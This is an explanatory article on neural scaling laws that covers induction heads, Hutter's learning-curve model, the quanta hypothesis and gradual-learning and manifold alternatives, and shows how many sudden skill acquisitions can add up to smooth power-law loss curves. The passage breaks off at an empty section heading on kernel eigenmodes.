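# How many abruptly learned skills can add up to smooth scaling curves

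## Smooth loss curves and sudden abilities

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage split into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next. The average quality of prediction improves so smoothly as networks grow and train for longer that a one-line formula fits it. Yet individual abilities sometimes appear suddenly. One explanation is that the smooth improvement is a sum of sudden ones, most of them far too small to see in the total.

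### Loss in bits

The usual score for a prediction is the cross-entropy loss. For one token it equals −log2(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. The loss is 1 bit when p is 1/2, 4 bits when p is 1/16, and 0 when p is 1. With natural logarithms, the loss is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The mean loss is the average of the losses on all predicted tokens. If one token has a loss of 1 bit and another has a loss of 4 bits, their mean loss is 2.5 bits, the same as for two tokens with losses of 2.5 bits each. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from the fact that different token losses can have the same mean.

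No model can bring the mean loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Suppose four continuations of a sentence are equally likely. The best possible forecast gives each of them 1/4, which costs 2 bits, and no amount of training will improve on that. The average of such unavoidable costs is the loss floor, and whatever a model loses above the floor is its excess loss. Hoffmann and colleagues built the floor into a widely used formula in 2022:

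L(N, D) = E + A/N^alpha_N + B/D^alpha_D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes E as the loss of an ideal model, the second term as the error from having only N parameters, and the third as the effect of training on only D tokens.

### Power laws

Each of the last two terms is a power law, so multiplying the resource by a given factor shrinks the term by a fixed factor, whatever the starting amount. Taking logarithms of y = c·N^-a gives log y = log c − a·log N, so a power law is a straight line with slope −a on a plot with two logarithmic axes. The power a is called the scaling exponent.

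The historical case for language is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the network design behind most language models, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the tables that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The loss fell as N^-0.076 when only the number of parameters (N) limited the model, and as D^-0.095 when only the amount of data (D) did. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still gives these exponents.

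The power-law exponents are small. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. A tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 16 percent, whether it goes from one million parameters to ten million or from a hundred million to a billion. No point on the line marks a size at which a model acquires a particular ability. Loss follows a similar pattern over training time. After an early transient, Kaplan and colleagues could fit the learning curves with a further power-law term in the number of training steps, with an exponent alpha_S of about 0.76.

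Any comparison of exponents should account for whether each fit includes a floor term. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole mean loss without one. They knew the loss would eventually level off, since language has non-zero entropy, but they saw no bend in the range they tested. If a floor exists, the total loss falls proportionally more slowly than the part above the floor, so a fit that subtracts the floor gives a larger exponent for the same curve.

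All this describes the curve but doesn't explain why cross-entropy should follow a power law, which remains unclear according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

### A sudden change inside one training run

The best-known sudden change in language models involves induction heads. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a pair of heads that together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a story has mentioned "the Dursleys", which the model receives in pieces ending in "urs" and "leys", and a second "urs" has just appeared. A head in an earlier layer has attached to each token a record of the token before it, so the old "leys" is marked as preceded by "urs". At the new "urs", a head in a later layer uses this record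 to locate "leys" and raises its probability. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training. It requires two layers because the second head uses the first head's output.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. Early in training, the gap was under 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models showed the increase too, and deeper models showed it earlier.

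The jump is well established, but it is less certain how much of it induction heads cause. In small models made only of attention layers, removing these heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from earlier text. For large models, the evidence is a correlation across about 15 snapshots of training, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the heads and the jump might both result from something else, such as the network first learning to combine its layers. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) shows the two changes coinciding more clearly in a smaller experiment. The network had to pick the correct one of two labels shown in the context, drawn from five labels in all. It first settled into choosing between the two at random, which gives a loss of 1 bit. The loss then fell suddenly almost to zero as the induction circuit formed.

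In the full language models, the change appears in the mean loss as a small bump, the only place where the curve departs from its steadily flattening shape. It is unusual for a single ability to be visible there. Text is full of repetition, so a mechanism for copying improves predictions on a great many tokens at once. Olsson and colleagues point out that learning arithmetic, by contrast, would make only a tiny difference to the same curve.

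### Why learning can stall and then take off

It may seem odd that training by small steps should produce a jump at all. The simplest case that does so has two weights, u and v, and asks their product to match a target of 1. Take the loss to be ½(1 − uv)². (This is squared error rather than cross-entropy, but the algebra is shorter.) Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, at these rates:

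du/dt = v(1 − uv)

dv/dt = u(1 − uv)

The speed of u is proportional to v, and the speed of v is proportional to u. If both start at 0.01, both barely move at first, but as each grows, it speeds up the other. The loss starts at 0.50 and is still 0.46 after three units of time, then drops to 0.05 by five units. After that, the factor (1 − uv) is close to zero and the curve flattens again. Starting both weights at 0.0001 instead doubles the wait before the drop, but the drop is just as steep. A single weight fitted directly to the target has no such plateau, and its loss falls fastest at the start.

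An induction circuit has the same structure on a larger scale. One head records the previous token and a later head searches for such records, and neither is of much use without the other. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, suggested that any circuit with several interacting parts should form this way, slowly and then quickly, though they labelled the idea speculative. Having several parts does not guarantee a jump, however. That year, other contributors to the AI Alignment Forum, where the post appeared, worked through larger versions of the two-weight problem. They found a plateau when a few products had to fit a simple target matrix. Under plain gradient descent, the plateau vanished when there were as many products as dimensions, because some of the random starting values then already pointed roughly the right way.

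### What counts as abrupt

Induction heads form while a single network trains. Much of the public discussion of sudden abilities is instead about emergence with scale, where an ability is absent in smaller trained models and present in larger ones. Wei and colleagues collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of short additions, subtractions and multiplications, and performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Nanda, Chan and colleagues note in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) that the cross-entropy loss of such models falls smoothly with scale while their scores on many benchmarks jump.

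In the arithmetic example, each point on the plot is a separate network tested after its training had ended, so the plot shows how ability changes with scale, not how it changes during training. An ability can jump during training without jumping with scale. When induction heads form, the gain from earlier text jumps, yet it ends at about 0.4 nats in models of many different sizes, so nothing emerges with scale beyond the step from one layer to two. Kaplan and colleagues found a conspicuous lump in their scaling plots at that step, and left the one-layer networks out of their fits. Induction heads may have caused the lump, but this is only a plausible guess, because nobody had described them yet and the paper did not make the connection.

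How sudden a jump looks also depends on the axis. Plots of emergence usually show model size on a logarithmic scale, so a rise that looks sudden may take a tenfold increase in parameters. In the induction-head study, the jump took 1 or 2 percent of the training run for the large models, but the total number of tokens they had seen doubled in that time.

A jump can also come from the scoring. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit climbs steadily from 50 to 90 percent, and errors on different digits are independent, its score rises from 3 to 59 percent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that some reported emergence arises this way. According to *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), they argue that another metric can turn the unpredictable jump into smooth improvement. Researchers dispute how much emergence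 this explains. The loss on a single token is a safer measure because it changes continuously with the token's probability and has no pass mark. Here, an abrupt transition means a plateau in the loss on one skill or token, then a rapid fall, then a second plateau, along a specified axis.

### The proposed reconciliation

Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes, and compared it to economic growth, which does not show which technologies are behind it. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers on the induction-head study, suggested how this could happen in a 2022 post with Lieberum. The post was mainly about grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, gets unseen ones right. Nanda guessed that sudden changes accompany the formation of circuits in general. Large models contain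 many circuits, which would form at different times, so the overall loss curve would be the sum of many tiny drops.

Many abruptly learned skills can plausibly add up to a smooth loss curve because the loss is averaged over all tokens. If a skill helps on one token in 100,000 and saves 3 bits each time, learning it abruptly lowers the mean loss by 0.00003 bits, which is too little to notice. But the learning times, the points at which each skill's main fall in loss is centred, have to be spread out, since a thousand skills learned at the same moment would produce one large drop.

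Nanda's evidence came mostly from toy problems. When a small transformer learned to add five-digit numbers, the loss on each of the six digits of the answer dropped separately, which made the total loss curve visibly bumpy. The total loss was a sum of sudden drops in this six-part task, but the result does not show that the same is true of language. In a later review of the work, Nanda wrote that the question needed much more evidence from real models.

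Many small drops in loss could add up to almost any declining curve, so the next step was to explain what shape the sum should have. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) supposed that prediction breaks down into discrete skills, or quanta, each either fully learned or not learned at all. They credited both the induction-head study and Nanda's conjecture. If networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequencies of use follow a power law, the mean loss follows one too. They acknowledged as a weakness that gradual improvement seems typical of large language models, and that it might be simpler to treat learning itself as smooth than to posit hidden steps beneath every smooth curve.

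A smooth total loss curve is equally consistent with skills learned abruptly and skills learned gradually, so we need other evidence to tell whether the individual skills are learned abruptly.

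## Theory: how many sudden steps add up to a power law

An earlier model without a neural network anticipated the quanta hypothesis. Two years before Michaud and colleagues published their account, *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) showed that a learner that only memorises can improve along a power law, provided that some of the items it must memorise are much rarer than others.

### A learner that only memorises

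Hutter, a researcher at DeepMind, wanted to explain why measured exponents are so small. When a model has a fixed number of quantities to estimate, its error typically falls as n^-1/2 or n^-1, where n is the number of examples. Language models improve far more slowly. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.095 for data. Hutter conjectured that exponents below 1/2 need data of unbounded complexity, so that a learner always has more to learn.

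His model therefore contains infinitely many items, such as words to classify. Each item has one correct label, and item i is drawn with probability p_i each time. The learner stores every item it sees with its label, so it makes an error only on items it hasn't seen before. It never generalises from one item to another.

An error on item i requires that the item was absent from the first n examples, which has probability (1 − p_i)^n, and that it turns up now, which has probability p_i. Adding up all the items gives the expected error:

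error(n) = sum over i of p_i(1 − p_i)^n

The shape of this curve depends entirely on the probabilities. With ten equally common items, the error is 0.9^n, which is 35 percent after 10 examples and 0.5 percent after 50. This exponential fall is much faster than any power law. If p_i is instead proportional to i^-(1+alpha), known as Zipf's law, the error falls as n^(-alpha/(1+alpha)), and a small alpha gives a small exponent. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) likewise describes one learner that produces an exponential curve or a power law depending on how often different situations arise.

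Distributions other than Zipf's law can also produce a power law in this model. Hutter found that exponentially falling probabilities give an error close to 1/n, and that even steeper ones give something similar. But measured exponents are far below 1, so only a distribution with a long tail of rare items could match them.

Hutter also tried the word frequencies of a real text, the first 20,469 words of a book in the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection of test files. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well, though not perfectly. More than half of the distinct words occurred only once, and a finite text has a rarest word, so with enough examples the error must fall exponentially. Hutter called the model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning. He did not know whether the relation between the two exponents would hold outside it, and he did not address scaling with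 model size.

### From stored items to skills

Michaud and colleagues replaced the stored items with skills, which can help on text the network has never seen. One of their examples is continuing "2534 + 7261 =". For large enough numbers, memorising every sum would be very inefficient, so a network does better to learn the procedure for addition.

Their hypothesis makes three claims:

- Many prediction problems break down into a list of all-or-nothing quanta, and a network's loss depends only on which of them it has learned.
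- Some quanta lower the mean loss more than others, which puts them in a natural order. An optimally trained network should learn them in that order, so a bigger network or a longer training run simply gets further down the list.
- The use frequencies follow a power law, with p_k proportional to k^-(1+alpha).

The paper adds two simplifications to turn its claims into a formula. First, each token depends on at most one quantum. The paper calls such tokens monogenic, a term from genetics. Second, every quantum saves the same number of bits, here called g, on each token where it helps. With equal gains, the most useful quantum is also the one used most often, so a network that learns quanta in order of usefulness also learns them in order of frequency.

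### Adding up the steps

Suppose a network has learned the first n quanta. A token that depends on any of these already has the lowest loss it can reach, while a token that depends on a later quantum costs g bits more than it needs to. The excess loss is therefore g times the share of tokens that depend on quanta still to come:

excess(n) = g × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + p_(n+3) + …)

It is easiest to see how this tail shrinks by cutting it into blocks. There are 1,000 quanta between ranks 1,001 and 2,000, and 2,000 quanta between ranks 2,001 and 4,000. The later block has twice as many quanta, but doubling the rank multiplies the use frequency by 2^-(1+alpha). The later block therefore contributes 2 × 2^-(1+alpha), or 2^-alpha, times as much as the earlier one. Each further doubling shrinks the contribution by the same factor, so the whole tail shrinks by 2^-alpha whenever n doubles, wherever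 it starts. That is a power law with exponent alpha. Replacing the sum with an integral gives the constant as well:

excess(n) ≈ g/(alpha·Z) × n^-alpha

Here Z is the sum of k^-(1+alpha) over all k, the number that makes the use frequencies add up to 1.

When alpha is 0.4, Z is about 3.1. The most common quantum helps on 32 percent of tokens, and the thousandth helps on about one token in 49,000. Once the network has learned a thousand quanta, about 5 percent of the original excess loss is left.

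Under the same formula, learning quantum n lowers the loss by g·p_n, which is about alpha/n of the excess loss. At n = 1,000 and alpha = 0.4, the step is 0.04 percent of the excess loss, far too small to see on a plot. At n = 10, it is roughly 4 percent. Any visible bumps in a mean loss curve should therefore appear early, when the network has learned only a few quanta.

Further progress also requires many more quanta. To halve the excess loss, n has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/alpha). *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives this rule for any resource on which loss depends as a power law. Halving the excess loss takes 5.7 times as many quanta at alpha = 0.4 and about 4,200 times as many at alpha = 0.083. The smaller value is the exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured across model sizes in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. At that exponent, frequencies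 fall so slowly that the first thousand quanta leave 54 percent of the excess loss, and the first million still leave 30 percent. If the theory describes language, most of the remaining improvement would have to come from an enormous number of skills that each help very rarely.

### Parameters, data and training steps

Nobody can count the quanta in a language model, so Michaud and colleagues restate the result in terms of things people can measure, using a separate assumption for each resource.

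For parameters, they assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/C quanta, so the excess loss falls as N^-alpha and alpha_N = alpha. A spelling rule and an algorithm for long addition probably need different amounts of capacity, but such differences change the exponent only if they vary systematically with rank. If the k-th quantum needs capacity proportional to k^c, N has to grow as n^(1+c) to fit the first n quanta, and the exponent drops to alpha/(1+c).

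For data scaling, the assumption is that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains at least tau examples of its use. A set of D tokens contains about D·p_k examples for quantum k, so the last quantum the network learns, n, satisfies D·p_n = tau. Since p_n is proportional to n^-(1+alpha), n grows as (D/tau)^(1/(1+alpha)). The excess loss is proportional to n^-alpha, and therefore to D^(-alpha/(1+alpha)), so alpha_D = alpha/(1+alpha). If alpha is 0.4 and tau is 100, learning the thousandth quantum requires about 4.9 million tokens.

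This argument applies when a network trains on a limited data set many times and learns all it can from it. Large language models mostly see fresh text, so they may instead be limited by how quickly they learn from the examples. Michaud and colleagues assume that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its use frequency. If the most common quantum takes T steps, quantum n takes T·n^(1+alpha) steps, and the exponent for training steps, alpha_S, is alpha/(1+alpha), the same as for data. At alpha = 0.4, the thousandth quantum takes about 16,000 times as long to learn as the first.

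The two-weight example from the previous section shows why this assumption is reasonable. Suppose the product of u and v matters on only a share p of the tokens. Averaging over all tokens then multiplies both weights' rates of change by p. The weights follow the same course, with the same plateau and drop, but take 1/p times as long. This holds for plain gradient descent on skills that do not interfere with one another. In Michaud and colleagues' artificial test task, learning time grew as p_k^-0.81, more slowly than expected, which made the loss curve steeper than the theory predicts.

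The exponents for data and steps are always smaller than the exponent for parameters, because new quanta are both more numerous and rarer. At alpha = 0.4, alpha_N is 0.4 and the exponents for data and steps are 0.29. Halving the excess loss then takes 5.7 times as many parameters but 11.3 times as much data. For any alpha, the data factor is exactly twice the parameter factor. Eliminating alpha gives alpha_D = alpha_N/(1+alpha_N), which can be tested against published scaling fits.

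The derivation treats parameters and data as separate limits on the number of quanta learned. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the two interact in real training, since larger networks also learn more from the same data, and extra data can make up for a smaller network.

### Why a higher threshold makes less noise

Hutter's learner is the case tau = 1, in which a single example is enough to learn an item. An item expected to appear 1.5 times in the data is missing 22 percent of the time, and one expected to appear 0.5 times is present 39 percent of the time. Two learners with equally large data sets will therefore have learned quite different items around the boundary between common and rare.

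With tau = 100, luck matters much less. A quantum with 150 expected examples will almost never fall short of 100, and one with 50 will almost never reach it. The wait for the hundredth example is the sum of a hundred separate waits. Their random variations largely cancel, so the relative spread of the total is about 1/√tau, or 10 percent. Michaud and colleagues cite the higher threshold as one reason their curves are less noisy than Hutter's. This is right when the learners being compared have the same number of quanta. For a fixed amount of data, a higher threshold can make the curves noisier, because it leaves fewer quanta at the boundary and each of them matters more.

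Some of the noise that Hutter describes comes from how he scores the learner, not from tau. He tests it on one new item at a time, so in a single run the error at any moment is either 0 or 1. Averaging over all predictions so far produces a smooth curve even from one run. Researchers normally measure a network's loss on a large test set, which removes this kind of noise.

### Unequal gains and imperfect order

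Assuming equal gains is convenient but unrealistic, because learning to predict a rare surname can reduce the loss by far more bits than learning to predict a comma. Michaud and colleagues tried other assumptions, starting from a network that gives a token only its base rate, p_k, until it learns the relevant quantum. Until then, the loss on that token is −log p_k, which is higher for rarer tokens.

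Suppose first that learning the quantum multiplies the probability by a fixed factor. This reduces the loss by the same number of bits for common and rare quanta, even if their starting losses differ, so the power law is unchanged.

If learning instead brings the loss on the token down to zero, learning a rare quantum reduces that loss more than learning a common one. The excess loss is then n^-alpha multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n. Michaud and colleagues describe the result as approximately a power law, and it looks almost straight on logarithmic axes, but its slope can be well below alpha. Differentiating their formula with alpha at 0.4 gives a local exponent of 0.30 at a thousand quanta and 0.34 at a million. With alpha at 0.083, the exponent at a thousand quanta is 0.036, less than half of alpha. Use frequencies estimated from the measured slope would therefore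 be badly wrong.

Zhao and Ren extend Hutter's learner to gains that follow a power law, so that a feature's frequency and its total contribution to the loss can fall with rank at different rates. In the notation used here, if the gain per use is proportional to k^-delta, the excess loss falls as n^-(alpha+delta), and the data exponent is (alpha+delta)/(1+alpha). The curve is still a power law, but the relation between the exponents changes. For example, suppose alpha = 0.4 and gains rise slowly with rank, as k^0.2. With fixed capacity per quantum, alpha_N is 0.2 and alpha_D is 0.14, whereas the equal-gains relation would predict an alpha_D of 0.17. If gains rise as fast as k^alpha, the loss is infinite and the model breaks down, unless the list of features is finite.

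The quanta do not have to be learned in an exact order either. Some could need ten times as many examples as others of equal frequency. As long as difficulty is unrelated to frequency, this shifts the whole loss curve sideways without changing its slope. The slope changes if rarer quanta tend to be harder.

Gradual learning can produce the same power law as sudden steps. Zhao and Ren compare a hard cutoff, where the learner has every feature up to some rank and none beyond it, with a smooth version, where the probability of having seen a feature declines gradually with its rarity. Both give the same exponent. For large data sets, the only difference is that the smooth version has less excess loss, about 10 percent less at a data exponent of 0.29.

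### Quanta the network never learns

A network might never learn some quanta, perhaps because gradient descent never finds the right circuit. Suppose it misses every M-th quantum, those with ranks M, 2M, 3M and so on. The quantum at rank kM is used M^-(1+alpha) times as often as the one at rank k. The frequencies of all quanta add up to 1, so the missing ones add exactly g·M^-(1+alpha) to the loss, however large the network becomes.

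The loss from the missing quanta is constant, so it raises the loss floor. The network still learns the remaining quanta in the usual order. If every Mth quantum is missing, the tail beyond rank n is (1 − 1/M) times what it was before, which lowers the constant in the formula but doesn't change the exponent in n^-alpha. With alpha = 0.4 and every tenth quantum missing, the floor rises by 4 percent of all the loss that the quanta could have removed.

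So a network can follow a clean power law even if it never learns some skills. The constant E in a fitted scaling formula may therefore include loss from skills that another design or training method would have learned, in addition to the unavoidable unpredictability of text. This result assumes that the missing skills are spread evenly along the list. If they become more common among rare quanta, the exponent changes as well.

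### Proofs for neural networks

The argument so far assumes that a network acquires skills one by one. Several groups have proved that training works this way in simplified settings.

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) replaces the network with a simpler model that can be solved exactly, and applies it to an artificial task made of many separate puzzles whose frequencies follow a power law. It gives the scaling laws for training time, data, parameters and compute, including their constants, whereas Michaud and colleagues had only sketched the exponents.

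Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, analysed a two-layer network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on fresh examples throughout. The network learns to imitate a weighted sum of many simple functions, each of which responds to the input along one hidden direction. The researchers identified a sharp transition time at which the network finds each direction. When the weights in this sum follow a power law, the abrupt individual learning curves add up to a smooth power law in the total error. The researchers derived exponents for how this error falls with the number of examples, training steps and parameters.

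The proof relies on a carefully arranged problem. The inputs are unstructured Gaussian noise, and the hidden directions are at right angles, which keeps the skills separate. The simple functions are symmetric and have no low-degree component that would give the network an easy early signal about the directions, so long plateaus are more likely. Unlike the skills in the quanta hypothesis, which differ in how often they help, the directions all affect every input and differ in how strongly they count.

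Small starting weights matter too. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) obtains power laws from step-like learning in the limit where the initial weights go to zero and the network is infinitely wide. In the two-weight example, smaller starting weights lengthened the wait before the drop. When several skills grow at different rates, shrinking the starting weights spaces their drops further apart in time until they happen one by one.

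These results concern shallow networks or similarly simple models. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) also studies such models, and derives plateaus, the one-by-one appearance of features and scaling laws from a single mechanism. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) instead studies a target with several layers. The target's first layer computes hidden features, each a polynomial of degree q in d random input values. The next layer squares the features and adds the squares, weighting the i-th in proportion to i^-gamma. A final function turns the sum into the output.

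Their learning algorithm averages the examples into a large matrix. In that matrix, each hidden feature produces a signal in proportion to its weight, while the limited number of examples, n, produces noise of size √(d^q/n). A feature stands out once its signal exceeds the noise. Leaving constants aside, feature i needs a number of examples of the order of

d^q × i^(2·gamma)

Wortsman Zurich and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers a feature when it has many more examples than that feature's threshold, and that it cannot when it has far fewer. They need the second result because a power law in the total error would not follow if the algorithm could learn weak features early. After n examples, it has recovered roughly (n/d^q)^(1/(2·gamma)) features, and the error is the sum of the squared weights of the rest. For gamma above 1/2, that error falls as n^-(1 − 1/(2·gamma)). If 2·gamma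 is written as 1+alpha, the exponent becomes alpha/(1+alpha), the same exponent that Hutter found for memorised items and Michaud and colleagues found for quanta.

In this proof, "sharp" means that the transition becomes abrupt on a logarithmic scale of the amount of data as d grows without limit. In simulations with d at 400, the steps were visibly rounded, although the features appeared in the predicted order and near the predicted numbers of examples. The error in each feature's estimate also kept shrinking as 1/n after recovery, so even here learning isn't strictly all or nothing.

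This setting is still far from a real language model. Wortsman Zurich and colleagues use Gaussian inputs and fix the hierarchy in advance. They also recover the layers one after another with an algorithm designed for that hierarchy, not by ordinary training. They cite earlier work connecting the algorithm to gradient descent, which is encouraging but not a proof. For gamma above 1/2, they prove the error rate only when the final function is linear, and conjecture that it holds more widely. For gamma below 1/2, the many weak features together outweigh the strong ones, and the error stays high until the algorithm has recovered most of them.

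### Where the use frequencies come from

All these models start from a power law in the use frequencies, or in the weights, and convert its exponent into the exponent of the loss. They do not explain why the frequencies should follow a power law. Michaud and colleagues assume that they do.

This is the most important gap because, as *Neural Quadratic Forms* points out, step-like learning of single features can add up to any declining curve. Hutter's equally common items gave an exponential curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes another alternative to a power law, using data generated by an artificial grammar with several levels of hidden rules. A network can infer the lowest-level rules only once it has enough examples to detect the correlations they create. The error then falls in a single S-shaped drop.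 Experiments with deep image-recognition networks confirmed this shape.

Skill frequencies might follow a power law because word frequencies do, but the evidence is only suggestive. In the book that Hutter examined, a word's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, which corresponds to alpha close to 0. The exponent measured for Pythia would imply skill frequencies proportional to k^-1.083, which is similar. However, predicting many different words can require the same skill, and predicting a single word may require several, so word and skill frequencies need not match. Frequencies also cannot be exactly proportional to 1/k over infinitely many ranks, because their sum would be infinite.

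Because alpha is a free parameter, the theory can fit almost any single exponent. Testing it requires either measuring separately how often skills are used or comparing the exponents for different resources. The assumption that quanta are independent is also doubtful, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. If a model must learn to add single digits before it can learn long addition, the order of learning depends partly on prerequisites and not only on how often each skill is used.

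The theory also does not specify how large a quantum is. Michaud and colleagues define it as an "indivisible computational module" but offer no test for whether addition is one quantum or twenty. We cannot determine this from the loss curve, because if every quantum were really two, each used on the same tokens and saving half as many bits, the list of quanta would be twice as long but the exponent would be the same.

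## Theory: the same curve without discrete skills

In the quanta hypothesis, a smooth curve comes from skills that a network either has or lacks, but the power law does not require skills to be all-or-nothing. If every skill improves gradually and is used as often as before, the mean loss falls with the same exponent.

### Gradual learning with the same exponent

Suppose the loss associated with skill k shrinks throughout training, at a rate proportional to the skill's use frequency. After training time t, a fraction exp(−c·p_k·t) of that loss remains, where c is a constant that sets the speed of learning. On an ordinary time axis, the loss on each skill falls fastest at the start and then flattens, with no plateau beforehand. If a fully learned skill saves g bits per use, the excess loss is

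excess(t) = g × sum over k of p_k × exp(−c·p_k·t)

The exponential is close to 0 for skills with a use frequency far above 1/(c·t), and close to 1 for skills far below it. The boundary lies at the rank where p_k = 1/(c·t), so it moves down the list at the same rate as the last quantum learned in the quanta derivation. The rare skills beyond it still contribute nearly as much loss as they did at the start. The excess loss therefore falls as t^-(alpha/(1+alpha)), as it does for sudden steps.

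The half-learned skills near the boundary don't change this. Let the remaining fraction be any decreasing function f(c·p_k·t) that starts at 1. Replacing the sum with an integral and substituting u = c·p_k·t gives, for large t,

excess(t) ≈ B × t^-(alpha/(1+alpha))

where B is proportional to the integral of u^(-1/(1+alpha))·f(u) over all positive u. The shape of f affects only this integral, which is a fixed number. A vertical drop, an S-shaped curve and an exponential decay all give the same exponent. The integral does have to be finite, so f cannot fall too slowly. If f has a power-law tail with an exponent below alpha/(1+alpha), the total takes on that smaller exponent.

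Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived and simulated a version of this in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*. They trained a single matrix to reproduce the output of a fixed one on 1,024 features, with the i-th most common feature appearing at a frequency proportional to i^-a. When all the features counted equally in the output, the loss fell with exponent (a − 1)/a, which is alpha/(1+alpha) if a = 1+alpha. The simulated curves closely followed the formula.

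The same sum describes Hutter's memorising learner, which acquires each item in one go. For rare items, the probability (1 − p_i)^n that the learner hasn't yet seen an item is almost exactly exp(−p_i·n). Its error curve, averaged over many runs, therefore nearly matches that of a learner that improves gradually on every item, and even a very precise measurement of the average could not tell the two apart.

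The loss curves of single skills do look different. Under exponential decay, the time at which 10 percent of a skill's loss remains is 22 times the time at which 90 percent remains. In the earlier two-weight example, with both weights starting at 0.01, the same fall takes only a 1.6-fold increase in time. A logarithmic time axis can hide this difference, because on it exponential decay also looks like a plateau, a fall and a second plateau. Evidence for sudden learning therefore has to include the width of the fall, not just the S shape.

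### The same problem in animal learning

Psychologists ran into this problem long before anyone trained language models. The average performance of a group of animals usually follows a smooth curve that rises quickly and then levels off. If each animal improves in one step, but after a different amount of training, the average still rises gradually and doesn't match any individual's curve. According to the neuroscience review *Slow or sudden*, Krechevsky warned about group averages in the 1930s and Estes returned to the subject in the 1950s, but an explicit analysis did not come for nearly another 50 years. In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam examined the curves of individual animals and found mostly abrupt changes, even though the group averages were smooth.

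Later work on individuals gave a more mixed picture. Harris fitted curves to individual rats learning to approach a food dispenser. The rats often started responding only after a delay, but their response rates then rose relatively gradually. A model in which learning grows smoothly from the first trial but produces responses only above a threshold fitted equally well. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) analysed 25,280 curves from people practising four cognitive tasks, with 500 measurements per curve. Several power laws joined end to end fitted better than a single one, and performance usually dipped briefly at the joins. These people learned in several stages rather than in a single step or along the smooth average curve.

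In a language model, the averaging is over tokens instead of animals. Looking at single tokens removes this averaging, but the loss on one token can still be a mixture if predicting that token depends on several skills.

So far, the argument has kept the list of skills and dropped only the suddenness. Other theories have no list of skills at all.

### Approximating a function on a surface

Sharma and Kaplan proposed in 2020 that a network improves because it approximates a smooth function in finer and finer detail. Inputs such as images have many coordinates, but they may vary in only d independent ways. They then lie on a d-dimensional surface, called a manifold, within the much larger space of possible inputs. (This is a surface formed by the data, unlike a feature manifold, on which a trained network represents a quantity.)

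Suppose a network with N parameters can divide the surface into about N cells and fit a simple function in each. The cells then have sides proportional to N^(-1/d). A linear fit within a cell misses the true function by an amount proportional to the side squared. The squared error is therefore proportional to the fourth power of the side, so it falls as N^(-4/d). Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, gives this as the generic rate for ReLU networks, which compute piecewise linear functions. If the network fits a constant in each cell instead, the squared error falls as N^(-2/d).

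The exponent is small when d is large because shrinking the cells then takes far more of them. Halving each cell's side takes 4 times as many cells in two dimensions and about 10^15 times as many in 50. If Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 equals 4/d, language data has about 53 dimensions.

Measuring the dimension separately can test this, although the theory could accommodate some mismatch. Zhao and Ren note that a deep network can use the same parameters in many cells, which would raise the exponent for a given dimension. They also show that excess cross-entropy is at most a constant times the squared error in the predicted probabilities, if those probabilities stay above a fixed minimum. This condition is hard to meet in language, because most of the vocabulary is very unlikely at any given point.

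Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to data. With D examples spread over the surface, the distance to the nearest example shrinks as D^(-1/d), so alpha_D should also be about 4/d. The manifold account therefore predicts equal exponents for parameters and data, whereas the quanta hypothesis always predicts a smaller exponent for data.

A larger network refines all the cells, so each token's loss should fall slowly along a power law as networks grow. Tokens in regions where the function bends sharply have a higher loss, but it should fall at a similar rate. This account gives no reason for a token's loss to stay flat across several model sizes and then drop suddenly.

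### Eigenmodes of a kernel

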